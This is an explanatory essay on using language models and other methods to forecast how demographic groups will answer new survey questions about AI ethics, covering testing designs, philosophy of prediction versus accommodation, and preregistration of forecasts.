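# Forecasting what groups will say on new AI-ethics questions, and testing the forecasts with new surveys

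## What it means to forecast answers to a question no one has asked

Opinion forecasting means predicting how people will divide over a survey question before anyone has asked them. Survey designers have long done this informally when they guess how people will answer a draft question. In the 2020s, researchers began to do it with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The text used to train these models includes many arguments in which people say what they want and why.

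Who should pay when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its owner with little supervision, buys something the owner did not authorize? The question has recently become practical. For now, the owner often pays. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported, citing the head of the company Nametag, that banks treat an agent's purchase as one the owner approved. A legislature considering a change would want to know what the public thinks is fair, and whether old and young people agree.

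A forecast for this question is a table with a row for each group and a column for each answer. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the format.

| Group | Company that runs the agent | Retailer | Owner | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomers | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Gen X | 50 | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| Gen Z | 46 | 23 | 21 | 10 |
| Millennials | 42 | 22 | 27 | 9 |

The order of the generations does have a basis in survey data on a related question. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey that asked 2,026 US adults whether they would feel uncomfortable if an agent used their card details for a purchase they had requested. Among Boomers, 65% said yes, compared with 52% of Gen X, 47% of Gen Z and 34% of Millennials. A forecaster who assumed that discomfort rises steadily with age would have wrongly predicted that Gen Z was the least uncomfortable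 group.

### The basic terms

An *opinion model* is any method, statistical or based on a language model, that produces rows like these. Each row is an *answer distribution*, the share of a group that chooses each answer option. A question with K options has K shares, which add up to one. A distribution doesn't show which person gives which answer, so a model can be wrong about many individuals and still be right about the group if its mistakes cancel out.

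A *group* is any set of people whom a survey can identify and count separately, but researchers define groups differently. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) crossed five levels of political ideology with two categories of gender and two of race. This produced twenty groups and, across 84 policy questions, 1,680 distributions to predict. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used twenty groups, but simpler ones of the kind pollsters publish, such as women or one party's voters. Combining several traits describes people more precisely but leaves fewer people in each group.

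*Ground truth* means the real people's answers that researchers score a forecast against. When those answers come from a survey, they only estimate what the whole population would say. Bang and colleagues calculate that if a population splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 100 people will typically miss the true shares by about five percentage points. The error is usually larger for groups within a sample, because they contain fewer people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with a survey of 1,161 residents of the Baltimore area, of whom only 51 were unemployed. A perfect forecast for the unemployed could still look mediocre when scored against so few people.

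A language model's *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered its training data. *Contamination* means that a survey's results are in that data, so the model can recall them instead of predicting them. Gong and colleagues used the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, as their ground truth. It came out in March 2023, before the October 2023 training cutoff of their model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They thought it unlikely that the figures for their groups were in the training data, but they could not rule it out because OpenAI does not disclose that data.

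Asking the model whether it remembers the results does not settle the matter. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models, ten times for each question, to give the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, and to answer only if they recalled the figures. All three replied every time that they did not. The paper acknowledges that this check covers only the published totals, so the models may still have trained on individual respondents' answers. A model may also use a figure that it cannot recite. Shor, Kennedy and Austin's *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) names three competing explanations of a correct prediction in its title, and a good score alone cannot show which is right.

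### Who wants such forecasts

Survey designers have the most immediate use for these forecasts, because space on a questionnaire is scarce. A question wastes space if nearly everyone answers it the same way, and often if the groups of interest do not differ on it. Designers normally find this out through a pilot with real respondents, which also shows whether the wording is clear and how large a sample the full survey needs. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) tries simulated answers as a pilot and keeps them out of the final data. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, suggest that designers could also drop questions whose answers a model already predicts well and use the space for others.

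A worsening shortage of willing respondents is behind this. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. It also reported in June 2026 that Gallup had begun research on simulated respondents. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in how that research turns out.

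Many public bodies have a different problem in that they never poll at all. Gong and colleagues point to elected representatives, candidates and jurisdictions that can't afford polls. A typical case would be a state regulator drafting refund rules for purchases by AI agents. The question is narrow, no national pollster has asked it in the regulator's words, and the rules may be due before survey results would be available.

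AI developers also have a reason to forecast opinion. A chatbot that advises people in many countries on contested matters will be closer to some groups' views than to others', and a developer who wants to correct for that has to know what the groups think. Some of the standard test material grew out of this concern. Bang and colleagues take some of their questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled to measure whose opinions language models represent. Such a collection has no answers on a novel issue, so the developer needs a forecast or a new survey.

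Some pollsters don't want these forecasts. The Pew Research Center, one of the main sources of public data on American opinion, does not use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Two days after saying so, Pew published its own tests of the technique in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which gave the answer "Not Really". The American Association for Public Opinion Research commissioned *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), guidance that Bafna and colleagues read as keeping people involved in every step where AI assists.

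### Ways to obtain a forecast

**Statistical extrapolation** starts from earlier surveys. In its simplest forms, the forecaster repeats the last result for the same question, borrows the result from another country, or averages the answers to other questions that had the same options. In more elaborate versions, the forecaster estimates which traits go with which answers. For the unauthorized purchase, a statistician might begin with each generation's views on liability for card fraud. The main weakness, as Kim and Lee point out, is that the earlier data must contain the traits that matter. The General Social Survey had no question about whether respondents were gay, lesbian or bisexual until 2008, so its older waves lack one of the best predictors of a person's view of same-sex marriage.

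**Human forecasters** state the share of people they expect to give each answer. They can draw on the news, conversations and their own sense of what is fair, and a machine method that cannot beat them is hard to justify on accuracy alone. Few studies compare the two. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as people did, though predicting how much an experiment shifts answers is a different task from predicting the answers themselves.

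**Simulated respondents** are language models that a researcher prompts to answer as a person with a given profile. Kim and Lee credit the approach to Argyle and colleagues. The researcher describes a person, such as a moderate white woman, asks the question and records the answer, then repeats this many times and counts the results. Profiles vary widely in detail. Gong and colleagues supplied only ideology, gender and race, and ran each query twenty times. Bafna and colleagues built one simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people who had taken the Baltimore survey in 2025, and gave the model that person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions.

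In **a direct request for the shares**, the researcher describes the group, gives the question and its options, and prompts the model to estimate what percentage will choose each one, without simulating individual respondents. Gong and colleagues needed one request for this, compared with twenty for simulation, and Bang and colleagues made it their standard method. Twenty simulated moderates tend to give much the same answer, whereas direct estimates can show that moderates disagree. The smallest models are poor at stating percentages, so for those Bang and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to each option as its next word.

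**A model trained on survey data** learns from real answers before it predicts new ones. Kim and Lee use an existing language model, unchanged, to convert the text of a question into a list of numbers. Their system learns two more such lists from the General Social Survey, one for the respondent and one for the year. A small network combines the three lists into a probability that this person, in that year, agrees with the statement, and a weighted average of these probabilities estimates the national share that agrees. The system represents a question only by its text, so it can take questions the survey never asked. Bafna and colleagues tried a lighter variant, fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a narrow set of examples, in this case the answers of 85 respondents.

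With any of these methods, a forecaster might be doing either frequency matching or reason modeling. *Frequency matching* predicts answers from how often similar questions got similar answers. *Reason modeling* predicts them from a model of why people in a group hold their views. To forecast answers about card liability, a forecaster matching frequencies would look for polls about fraudulent charges. One modeling reasons would consider whether a group sees the agent as a tool, whose owner answers for it, or as a product that failed. The two approaches will usually give the same forecasts on familiar subjects, which is one reason to look for unfamiliar ones.

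### Three kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of unasked question is *an old question on a new date*. When a pollster asks about the president's performance every week, last week's result is a strong forecast of this week's. Kim and Lee also estimate past answers, which they call retrodiction. For example, they estimate what Americans would have said about same-sex marriage in years when the General Social Survey did not ask.

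*New wording on an old subject* goes a step further, and the question about an unauthorized purchase is an example. In a survey of 1,000 Americans with the payments company Visa, YouGov asked those likely to use shopping agents who bears primary responsibility for an unwanted purchase. The company offering the AI service was chosen by 33%, the user by 28% and the AI's developer by 22%. Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, surveyed consumers in the United States and Britain, and HomePage News' *Consumer Trust Lagging Adoption for Agentic AI* reports that 50.8% held the AI platform responsible. Forkast gives the remaining answers as 23.2% for the retailer or brand and 18.7% for the consumer. YouGov offered two kinds of AI company, and their combined share of 55% is close to Riskified's 50.8%. The two surveys covered different people, so the near match may be luck, but either result would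 have given a forecaster a decent starting point for predicting the other.

A *novel issue* is a subject that no earlier survey question has covered. One issue that may still be novel is who owes the money when an AI agent hires a second agent and the second one overspends. People asked this for the first time will look for a comparison, such as an employee, a subcontractor or a faulty appliance. Different groups may choose different comparisons, and there is no earlier poll that records which ones they choose.

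Most tests that researchers describe as using new questions involve only a new date or new wording. This is partly because, as Kim and Lee observe, the big surveys tend to add a question after its subject has attracted public interest, and by then somebody else has usually polled it. Pollsters also repeat questions to measure change. When Bang and colleagues set aside two weekly reports of a US poll as a final check, 73 of the 126 questions had already appeared in the previous five reports. In addition, a researcher who wants to ask about a truly novel issue generally has to pay for the survey.

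A question described as "unasked" or "new" may be new only to a particular dataset or survey. Kim and Lee use "unasked opinion prediction" for questions with no answers in the training data, though the data may include answers to other questions on the same subject. Of Bafna and colleagues' 22 new questions, ten had appeared in 2024 but not in 2025, three were old questions with a new response scale, and nine were "completely novel". Those nine include questions about fear of deportation and trust in Johns Hopkins University. They were new to the Baltimore survey, but pollsters had long asked Americans about deportation and trust in universities. How new a question is affects how accurately it can be forecast. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* notes that simulated answers came close on Donald Trump's approval rating and did badly on less polarized and novel questions.

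### Three kinds of test

In a *held-out test*, researchers take questions from an existing survey and withhold the answers from the model. This ensures that they didn't fit the method to those answers, although the answers may have been in the language model's original training data. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) predicts the answers that members of a Dutch panel gave in 2023 and 2024 from their earlier answers. It calls the later answers "post-cutoff", but the cutoff is the date used to split the panel's data, not the end of the models' training data. The models came out well after that date, so this is a held-out test.

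A *post-cutoff test* uses surveys conducted after the model's training cutoff, so a model without web search cannot have had access to the results. Bang and colleagues collected 250 poll questions that nine pollsters fielded between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after every model they tested had been trained. But a model may still have learned the results of the same question from an earlier month, and researchers who can already see the answers may unintentionally choose a prompt that fits them.

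A *registered prospective test* also closes the second gap. Researchers publicly commit to their forecasts and analysis before collecting any target answers, which rules out both recalling those answers and adjusting the forecasts or analysis to fit them. Bafna and colleagues registered their test on 8 July 2026, between the final questionnaire and the first interviews.

Even a strictly tested forecast may be about a question that has been asked before. Bafna and colleagues also registered forecasts for six questions about transport problems that the survey had asked in identical words the year before. Each simulated respondent was given its 2025 answers in the prompt and repeated them. Because the public's answers had hardly changed, the forecasts were almost exactly right.

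## Why a forecast made in advance is a stronger test than a fit to past surveys

A forecast fixed in advance can still be weak evidence, as were the six transport forecasts that Bafna and colleagues registered. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about what predicting a result in advance adds, and their answers help in deciding which survey tests are worth running.

### Prediction and accommodation

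A theory that fits a fact *accommodates* it if the author built the theory to fit that fact, and *predicts* it otherwise. *Predictivism* is the view that predicted facts support a theory more than accommodated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) begins its history of the debate with William Whewell, who held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that the extra support comes from that ground, so a lucky guess gains no support from being made in advance.

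A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports giving more weight to predictions made in advance. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads on the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss, also with heads on the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same hypothesis on the same evidence, yet most people would trust only the second person's prediction for the last toss. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas anyone can recite results they have seen.

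In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), John Worrall argues that how strongly evidence supports a theory depends on how it was used to build the theory, not on when it was found. Many theories have a core claim and some free parameters, which are numbers that the core leaves open. The wave theory's core claim is that light is a wave, which does not fix the wavelength of any color. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. Those bands then support the completed theory only for someone who already has reason to accept the core. If the completed theory also correctly predicts what the light does at a single slit, with nothing left to adjust, that success supports the core too. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but it can count as a prediction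 because he did not use it to build general relativity. Worrall defends this account against Maher's.

For Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, the trouble with accommodation is overfitting. Data contain noise, and a method with enough adjustable parts will fit the noise as well as the pattern, then do badly on new data. They imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If nobody can inspect the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. If anyone can inspect them, an observer can calculate a score for each, due to the statistician Akaike:

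log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. The score estimates how well the model will predict, and once an observer has the score for both theories, who saw which data first no longer matters. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

White (2003; also summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) compares a theorist to an archer. A theory may fit the data because its author designed it to, or because the author's way of choosing theories aims reliably at the truth. Only a fit that wasn't designed is evidence of good aim. White thinks this advantage remains even when everyone has all the evidence, because nobody fully understands how reliable their own methods are.

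Others reply that only the content of the theory and the evidence matters. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, counts the share that are black, and proposes that the urn has about that share. The data support this hypothesis very well, although it came straight from them. Howson also explains why prediction looks better. A theory with a parameter filled in makes a stronger claim than its core alone, so it starts out less probable, and a rival that needed no adjustment can come out ahead regardless of timing. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2021) argues that accommodation, or fitting a theory to existing data, even has an advantage, because nobody had a motive to make the data fit a theory that did not yet exist. That is a reason to have someone with no stake in the forecast carry out the survey.

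Howson's reply seems right in principle, but it is little help with opinion models because it works only if an observer can examine the theory. Nobody can search a language model's billions of parameters to find out whether it has stored a poll result, and counting those parameters as k would be pointless because most of them have nothing to do with surveys.

The researcher can also adjust the model, the level of detail in the profiles, and the prompt. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites work in which even the formatting of a prompt changed the output dramatically. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on an old survey. All 20 have a true average error of eight points, but chance moves each measured error up or down with a standard deviation of one point. If those chance errors are independent, the best prompt will typically show an error of about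 six points on the old survey, but its error on the next survey will typically be about eight. A forecast fixed in advance avoids this mistake because the researcher chooses the prompt before seeing the results.

### Recall, frequency matching and reasons

An opinion model can forecast a survey correctly by recalling published results, matching frequencies from similar questions, or modeling people's reasons. If the survey took place after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have recalled its results. By White's argument, a correct forecast then suggests that the method is reliable. But frequency matching is also reliable when new questions resemble old ones, so a later survey alone can't distinguish it from modeling reasons. Distinguishing them requires questions that differ from the old ones or a comparison with a simpler method.

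| Test that the forecast passes | Could recall explain it? | Could frequency matching explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions from a published survey | Yes | Yes |
| Survey after the training cutoff | No | Yes |
| Survey after the cutoff, and the forecast beats a nearest-question baseline | No | Yes, but not by copying the closest question |
| Survey after the cutoff, with paired questions that differ in one morally relevant feature | No | Only if earlier polls contain a similar contrast |

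A *nearest-question baseline* is a simple frequency matcher. For each new question, it copies the answers to the most similar old question. Bafna and colleagues built one from 135 questions in the 2025 Baltimore survey, measuring similarity by shared words. They used it to rank their 22 new questions by average answer, then computed the rank correlation with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The baseline scored 0.22 and the language model GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. For predicting which questions would divide city from county residents, the scores were 0.21 and 0.88. Copying the closest earlier question does not explain GPT-4.1's results.

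The baseline, however, was better at ranking questions by how much people's answers varied (0.43 against 0.31) and by the gap between conservatives and liberals (0.35 against 0.08). The result for the conservative-liberal gap means less than it seems to, because that ranking was mostly noise. Agreement on it between two random halves of the real respondents was only 0.35.

Even a clear win over this baseline is weak evidence that a language model captures the reasons behind people's answers. The baseline paired all four questions about how often people walk, cycle, drive and take public transit with a question about religious attendance. It also had only one survey to search, whereas a language model has been trained on polls from many places. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) used a better version, which compared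 questions by meaning and also looked for the most similar country. That version also did worse than language models, with or without fine-tuning. A demanding baseline would search a large archive by meaning and convert between answer scales. A model that beat it might still be combining the answers to many earlier questions.

### A pair of questions about companion AI

Precedents help less with two questions that differ in one morally relevant feature. Suppose a survey asks half its respondents whether it is acceptable for a lonely adult to have an AI companion as a close friend, and asks the other half the same question about a lonely ten-year-old. No earlier poll has asked about children's AI companions. Another item identifies two groups: people who care most about the freedom to choose one's relationships, and people who care most that a friendship is genuine. The figures below are invented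 forecasts of the percentage who will answer "acceptable".

| Forecaster | Freedom group, adult | Freedom group, child | Genuineness group, adult | Genuineness group, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple frequency matcher | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Frequency matcher that also uses polls on children's social media | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Reason model | 60 | 25 | 30 | 22 |

The simple frequency matcher finds the same precedent for both questions, a poll about adults, because the wording is nearly identical. The better matcher also finds polls in which approval of social media fell by 20 points when the user was a child, so it lowers its forecast for each group by 20 points. The reason model starts from why people in each group accept or reject companions. The freedom group accepts them because adults may decide for themselves, and few people think a ten-year-old can make that decision, so the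 model predicts a steep fall in acceptance. Most of the genuineness group already objects that a program cannot return affection, and that objection applies equally at any age, so the model predicts only a small fall.

All three forecasters make the same predictions about adults, so a survey with questions only about adults could not distinguish them, however early they made their forecasts. The better frequency matcher and the reason model could also agree about children if the social media polls gave separate results for the same two groups and showed the same uneven fall. A further version, such as one in which the child's parents have agreed, might then distinguish them. The reason model would predict a partial recovery in the freedom group, since an adult has now made the choice, and almost no change in the genuineness group.

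The forecast should be scored on how far acceptance falls from the adult version to the child version. A forecaster who overestimates acceptance by five points in both versions still gets the fall right. The measured fall is still subject to sampling error, with a margin of about six points when 500 people answer each version. In a group with only 50 people per version, the margin is nearly 20 points, too wide to tell a fall of 35 points from a fall of 20.

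In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) used paired questions of this kind to test moral judgments. They changed a few words in each of 30 short scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot, then had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). On the originals, the ratings of four models correlated almost perfectly with people's. In one scenario, "a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners" became one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners. People's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Over all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and the models' by between 0.42 and 1.25.

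Those models are several generations old, and some of the altered scenarios were absurd (one involves closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito"), although the instructions warned that odd wording was not an error. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, some of them newer, on more natural dilemmas about breaking a moral rule to help someone, and compared them with 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People became 12.2 percentage points more willing to break the rule when the person in need was close to them, such as a family member, and 8.3 points more willing when the text spelled out the benefits. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

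Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also did not predict agreement on how verdicts shifted when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini matched people's verdict on 65% of the originals, while OpenHermes, a small open model, matched it on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely on two of the three kinds of change. The human sample was small, with about 33 people per version if it was split evenly.

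Both studies tested the models' own judgments of the cases, not their forecasts of what a named group would answer. A model could judge a case one way and still correctly predict that most people judge it another way. The results are still a reason for caution about scores on single questions, because a model can match people's answers to the original wording but miss how those answers change when the facts change.

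### How one person's answers fit together

People's reasons should also be consistent across questions. Someone who objects to companion AI because it isn't genuine will probably raise the same objection on other topics. Matching the share of people who give each answer, covering the range of their views and responding correctly to a change of group are related, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that none can replace the others.

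In one scenario from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), people and five models rated a physician who either reported a colleague's fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. Both groups rated the physician's character higher for reporting. But reporting barely changed people's ratings of how much the physician was motivated by a wish to help (−0.01 on a six-point scale), while it raised every model's ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the physician who reported as more hostile toward the colleague, a change that was mostly absent from the models' ratings.

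A larger study, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, October 2026), looks at whole questionnaires. It used 100 questions each from the World Values Survey (2,594 US respondents) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 US respondents). Six language models answered as people with given traits, such as women in their thirties, with 100 simulated respondents for each combination of traits. Each prompt included up to three of that simulated respondent's earlier answers, so later answers could depend on them.

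They treat each respondent, real or simulated, as a point defined by all of that person's answers, and measure the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which describes the people the simulation represents worst. To get the *respondent coverage gap*, they divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means that the simulated group is as close to the real people as a second sample of real people would be, and higher scores are worse.

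| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real shares | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |
| The same six, after correction to the real shares | 1.126 to 1.150 | 1.178 to 1.232 |

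Every language model did worse than a procedure that draws each answer separately, ignoring any connection between one person's views. Adjusting the models' answers to match the real shares on every question helped but did not close the gap. More capable models, more reasoning and a full history of earlier answers also helped in some cases, but none of them made a model do as well as the statistical model of pairs. Some models produced answers clustered around those of typical respondents and left out unusual people. Others, in the election survey, produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

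Scoring question by question can miss whether simulated respondents combine views the way real people do. Suppose half of a group accepts companion AI and supports legal rights for AI systems, and the other half rejects both. Simulated respondents who answer each question by tossing a coin will split about 50 to 50 on each, which earns a nearly perfect score. Yet about half of them will hold a combination of views that nobody in the group holds. In a related result, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models reproduced a group's spread of answers much better than they predicted the answers of individuals in it.

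This matters to a regulator who asks what proportion of the people who accept companion AI also want limits on it, but it need not matter to someone who wants only the share of people who give each answer to one question. A bad score on the measure is evidence against the idea that a model represents why people hold their views, but a good score does not establish that idea, because the best result came from a statistical model that contains no reasons. Kumagae and Kaneko also fitted that model to the same people they scored it against, an advantage no one has on a question that has not yet been asked.

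### Objections to testing for reasons

A frequency matcher may forecast better than a correct account of people's reasons. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticizes the common assumption that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, report results that fit that criticism. They predicted individual answers to 14 questions in a Taiwanese election survey from each person's demographic details and answers to 28 other questions. A random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees, was right 58.3% of the time, and the best of three language models 52.1%. On independence from or unification with China, the forest scored 56.1% and the language models averaged 23.3%. But the forest was trained on about 960 other people's answers to the question it was predicting.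 Nobody has such answers for a new issue, so the forest could not have forecast opinion on one.

Answers to similar questions may also reflect people's reasons. In the same study, a statistical model that used only demographic details scored 47.0%, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (46.6%). Nearly all the useful information was in people's other answers, which express what they value. A frequency matcher with enough of those answers has in effect picked up some of the reasons, so the two approaches become harder to distinguish. I expect their forecasts to differ only on a question that separates considerations earlier questions kept together, as the child's version of the companion question separates freedom from genuineness.

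People's stated reasons may not drive their answers. Sauter and Schirmer draw on Jonathan Haidt's view that moral approval comes more from immediate emotion than from deliberation. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), the explanations of AI agents built to represent particular people sometimes resembled those people's own even when the answers differed. A model's explanations are even weaker evidence of why people answer as they do. The training method in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) has a model write out its reasoning, but the main reward is for matching the survey answer, whether or not the reasoning resembles the respondent's. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives the model a group's most popular answer and asks it to explain why that answer is popular.

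Paired questions avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on anyone's explanation. If the word "child" sets off a protective feeling that respondents would never mention, their answers will still shift, and a good forecast will include the shift. But a single pair cannot identify the cause of the shift. A ten-year-old differs from an adult in judgment, vulnerability and legal standing, so finding out which difference changes people's answers requires several versions of the question, each given to different respondents.

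## How forecasts are registered, fielded and scored

A registered prospective test has a fixed order. Researchers finish the questionnaire, freeze the forecasting method, deposit the forecasts, survey people, score the forecasts and report any departures from the plan.

### Finishing the questionnaire

Researchers settle the wording before anyone makes a forecast, because a forecast applies to particular words, answer options and respondents. If they can still edit the questions after seeing the forecasts, they can drop questions that look hard for the model. A pilot with real respondents produces early answers to the target questions, so the people making the forecasts must not see the results.

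The questionnaire also determines who gets each question, which can change how accurate a forecast looks. In Baltimore, Bafna and colleagues forecast that residents would have worked an average of 5.6 of the past 14 days. In the survey, only people with jobs got this question, and they averaged 9.6 days, four more than forecast. Counting everyone else as zero brings the average down to 5.5, almost exactly the forecast.

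Researchers also name in advance the questions that will count. Bafna and colleagues chose 22 for their main test and set aside the six repeated transport questions. The correlation for the ranking by average answer was 0.71 on the 22 and 0.86 on all 28. Because they had already chosen the 22, they could not switch to the full set after seeing its higher correlation.

### Freezing the method

A table in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists about thirty choices that can change the result of a study using language models. They include the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the number of retries after a failed request, and the parsing code, which converts the model's replies into answer options. A model's name doesn't identify the exact version, because developers release several versions under one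 name.

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate toward it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed no anchoring, some the reverse of it, and some more than people typically show. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported that they all behave like people.

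In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) use "PARKing" ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") to mean rewriting a prompt until it gives the expected result. They mainly advise against using language models for most data analysis, but they also recommend registering prompts along with a record of how they were developed. Looking for a single best prompt doesn't avoid the problem, because in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, settings that reproduced one feature of the human data well generally did no better than others on a different feature.

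Some researchers doubt that registration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Another objection is that someone could try hundreds of prompts and register only the best one, so Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests. In opinion forecasting, trying many prompts does little harm if they are tested only on old surveys, because the new survey is still a fresh test. It would be much more harmful to deposit twenty forecasts and report only the best one, so the registration should name one main forecast and the final report should include every forecast deposited.

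The plan should also cover the statistical tests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which tests belong together, because the more tests a researcher runs, the more likely one is to succeed by chance. Bafna and colleagues planned five comparisons between groups and required each to pass at the 1% level instead of the usual 5%.

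Group definitions and baselines also need to be registered in advance. Otherwise, someone could later widen or narrow the gap between conservatives and liberals by adding moderates to the conservative group or removing them, or could choose a weak baseline. Bafna and colleagues added their nearest-question baseline after the main analysis, so the finding that GPT-4.1 beat it is weaker evidence than the registered results.

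### Asking for shares or collecting answers one at a time

A plan that names GPT-4o as the forecaster but omits how it will be prompted leaves open a choice that can halve the error. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested that model on 100 Pew survey questions with five-point answer scales. For each question, they compared 100 simulated respondents, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, with one direct request for the share of the whole population choosing each answer. The average total variation distance, the fraction of people a forecast puts on the wrong answer, was 0.46 for the simulated respondents and 0.22 for the direct request.

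The simulated respondents did badly because their answers hardly varied. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same simulated person 50 times, and for 57% of the person-question pairs they tried, all 50 answers were identical. In a simpler test, the model was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 attempts, although it stated the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Using profiles copied from the people who had really answered each question did not help, and the distance was 0.48. The direct method beat the simulated respondents even on the 25 questions where its stated shares were least accurate, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

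Gong and colleagues found a similar advantage with GPT-4o-mini, for which the direct request was closer to the real distribution in 77.3% of cases.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues tested three small open models on five artificial distributions before and after this training, and the average distance rose from about 0.20 to between 0.34 and 0.54. The untuned versions may contain much the same information about opinion. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), untuned models matched or beat a forecast of equal shares in most set-ups when asked for percentages. Small changes to the prompt also matter. Randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the profile cut GPT-4o's distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

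The gap may be smaller in newer models. Bang and colleagues compared direct estimates with the averaged answers of sixteen simulated people. Direct estimates from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol were as accurate as a random sample of 20 real people, and its averaged simulated answers were as accurate as a sample of 16. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 23 and 22. The study used different questions and a different score, so the results don't show whether newer models have become better at sampling. Fable 5.2's figure for direct estimates rose from 23 to 26.5 when it was asked one question at a time instead of twenty.

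### Keeping web search off, or keeping a log

When researchers deposit a forecast before the fieldwork, the model cannot find the target answers through a web search. It may still find another pollster's version of the question and copy the result, even though the researchers believed the subject was new. Researchers can prevent this by turning search off, or at least detect it by logging every query and page. Bang and colleagues disabled all tools and instructed the models to answer from their own knowledge.

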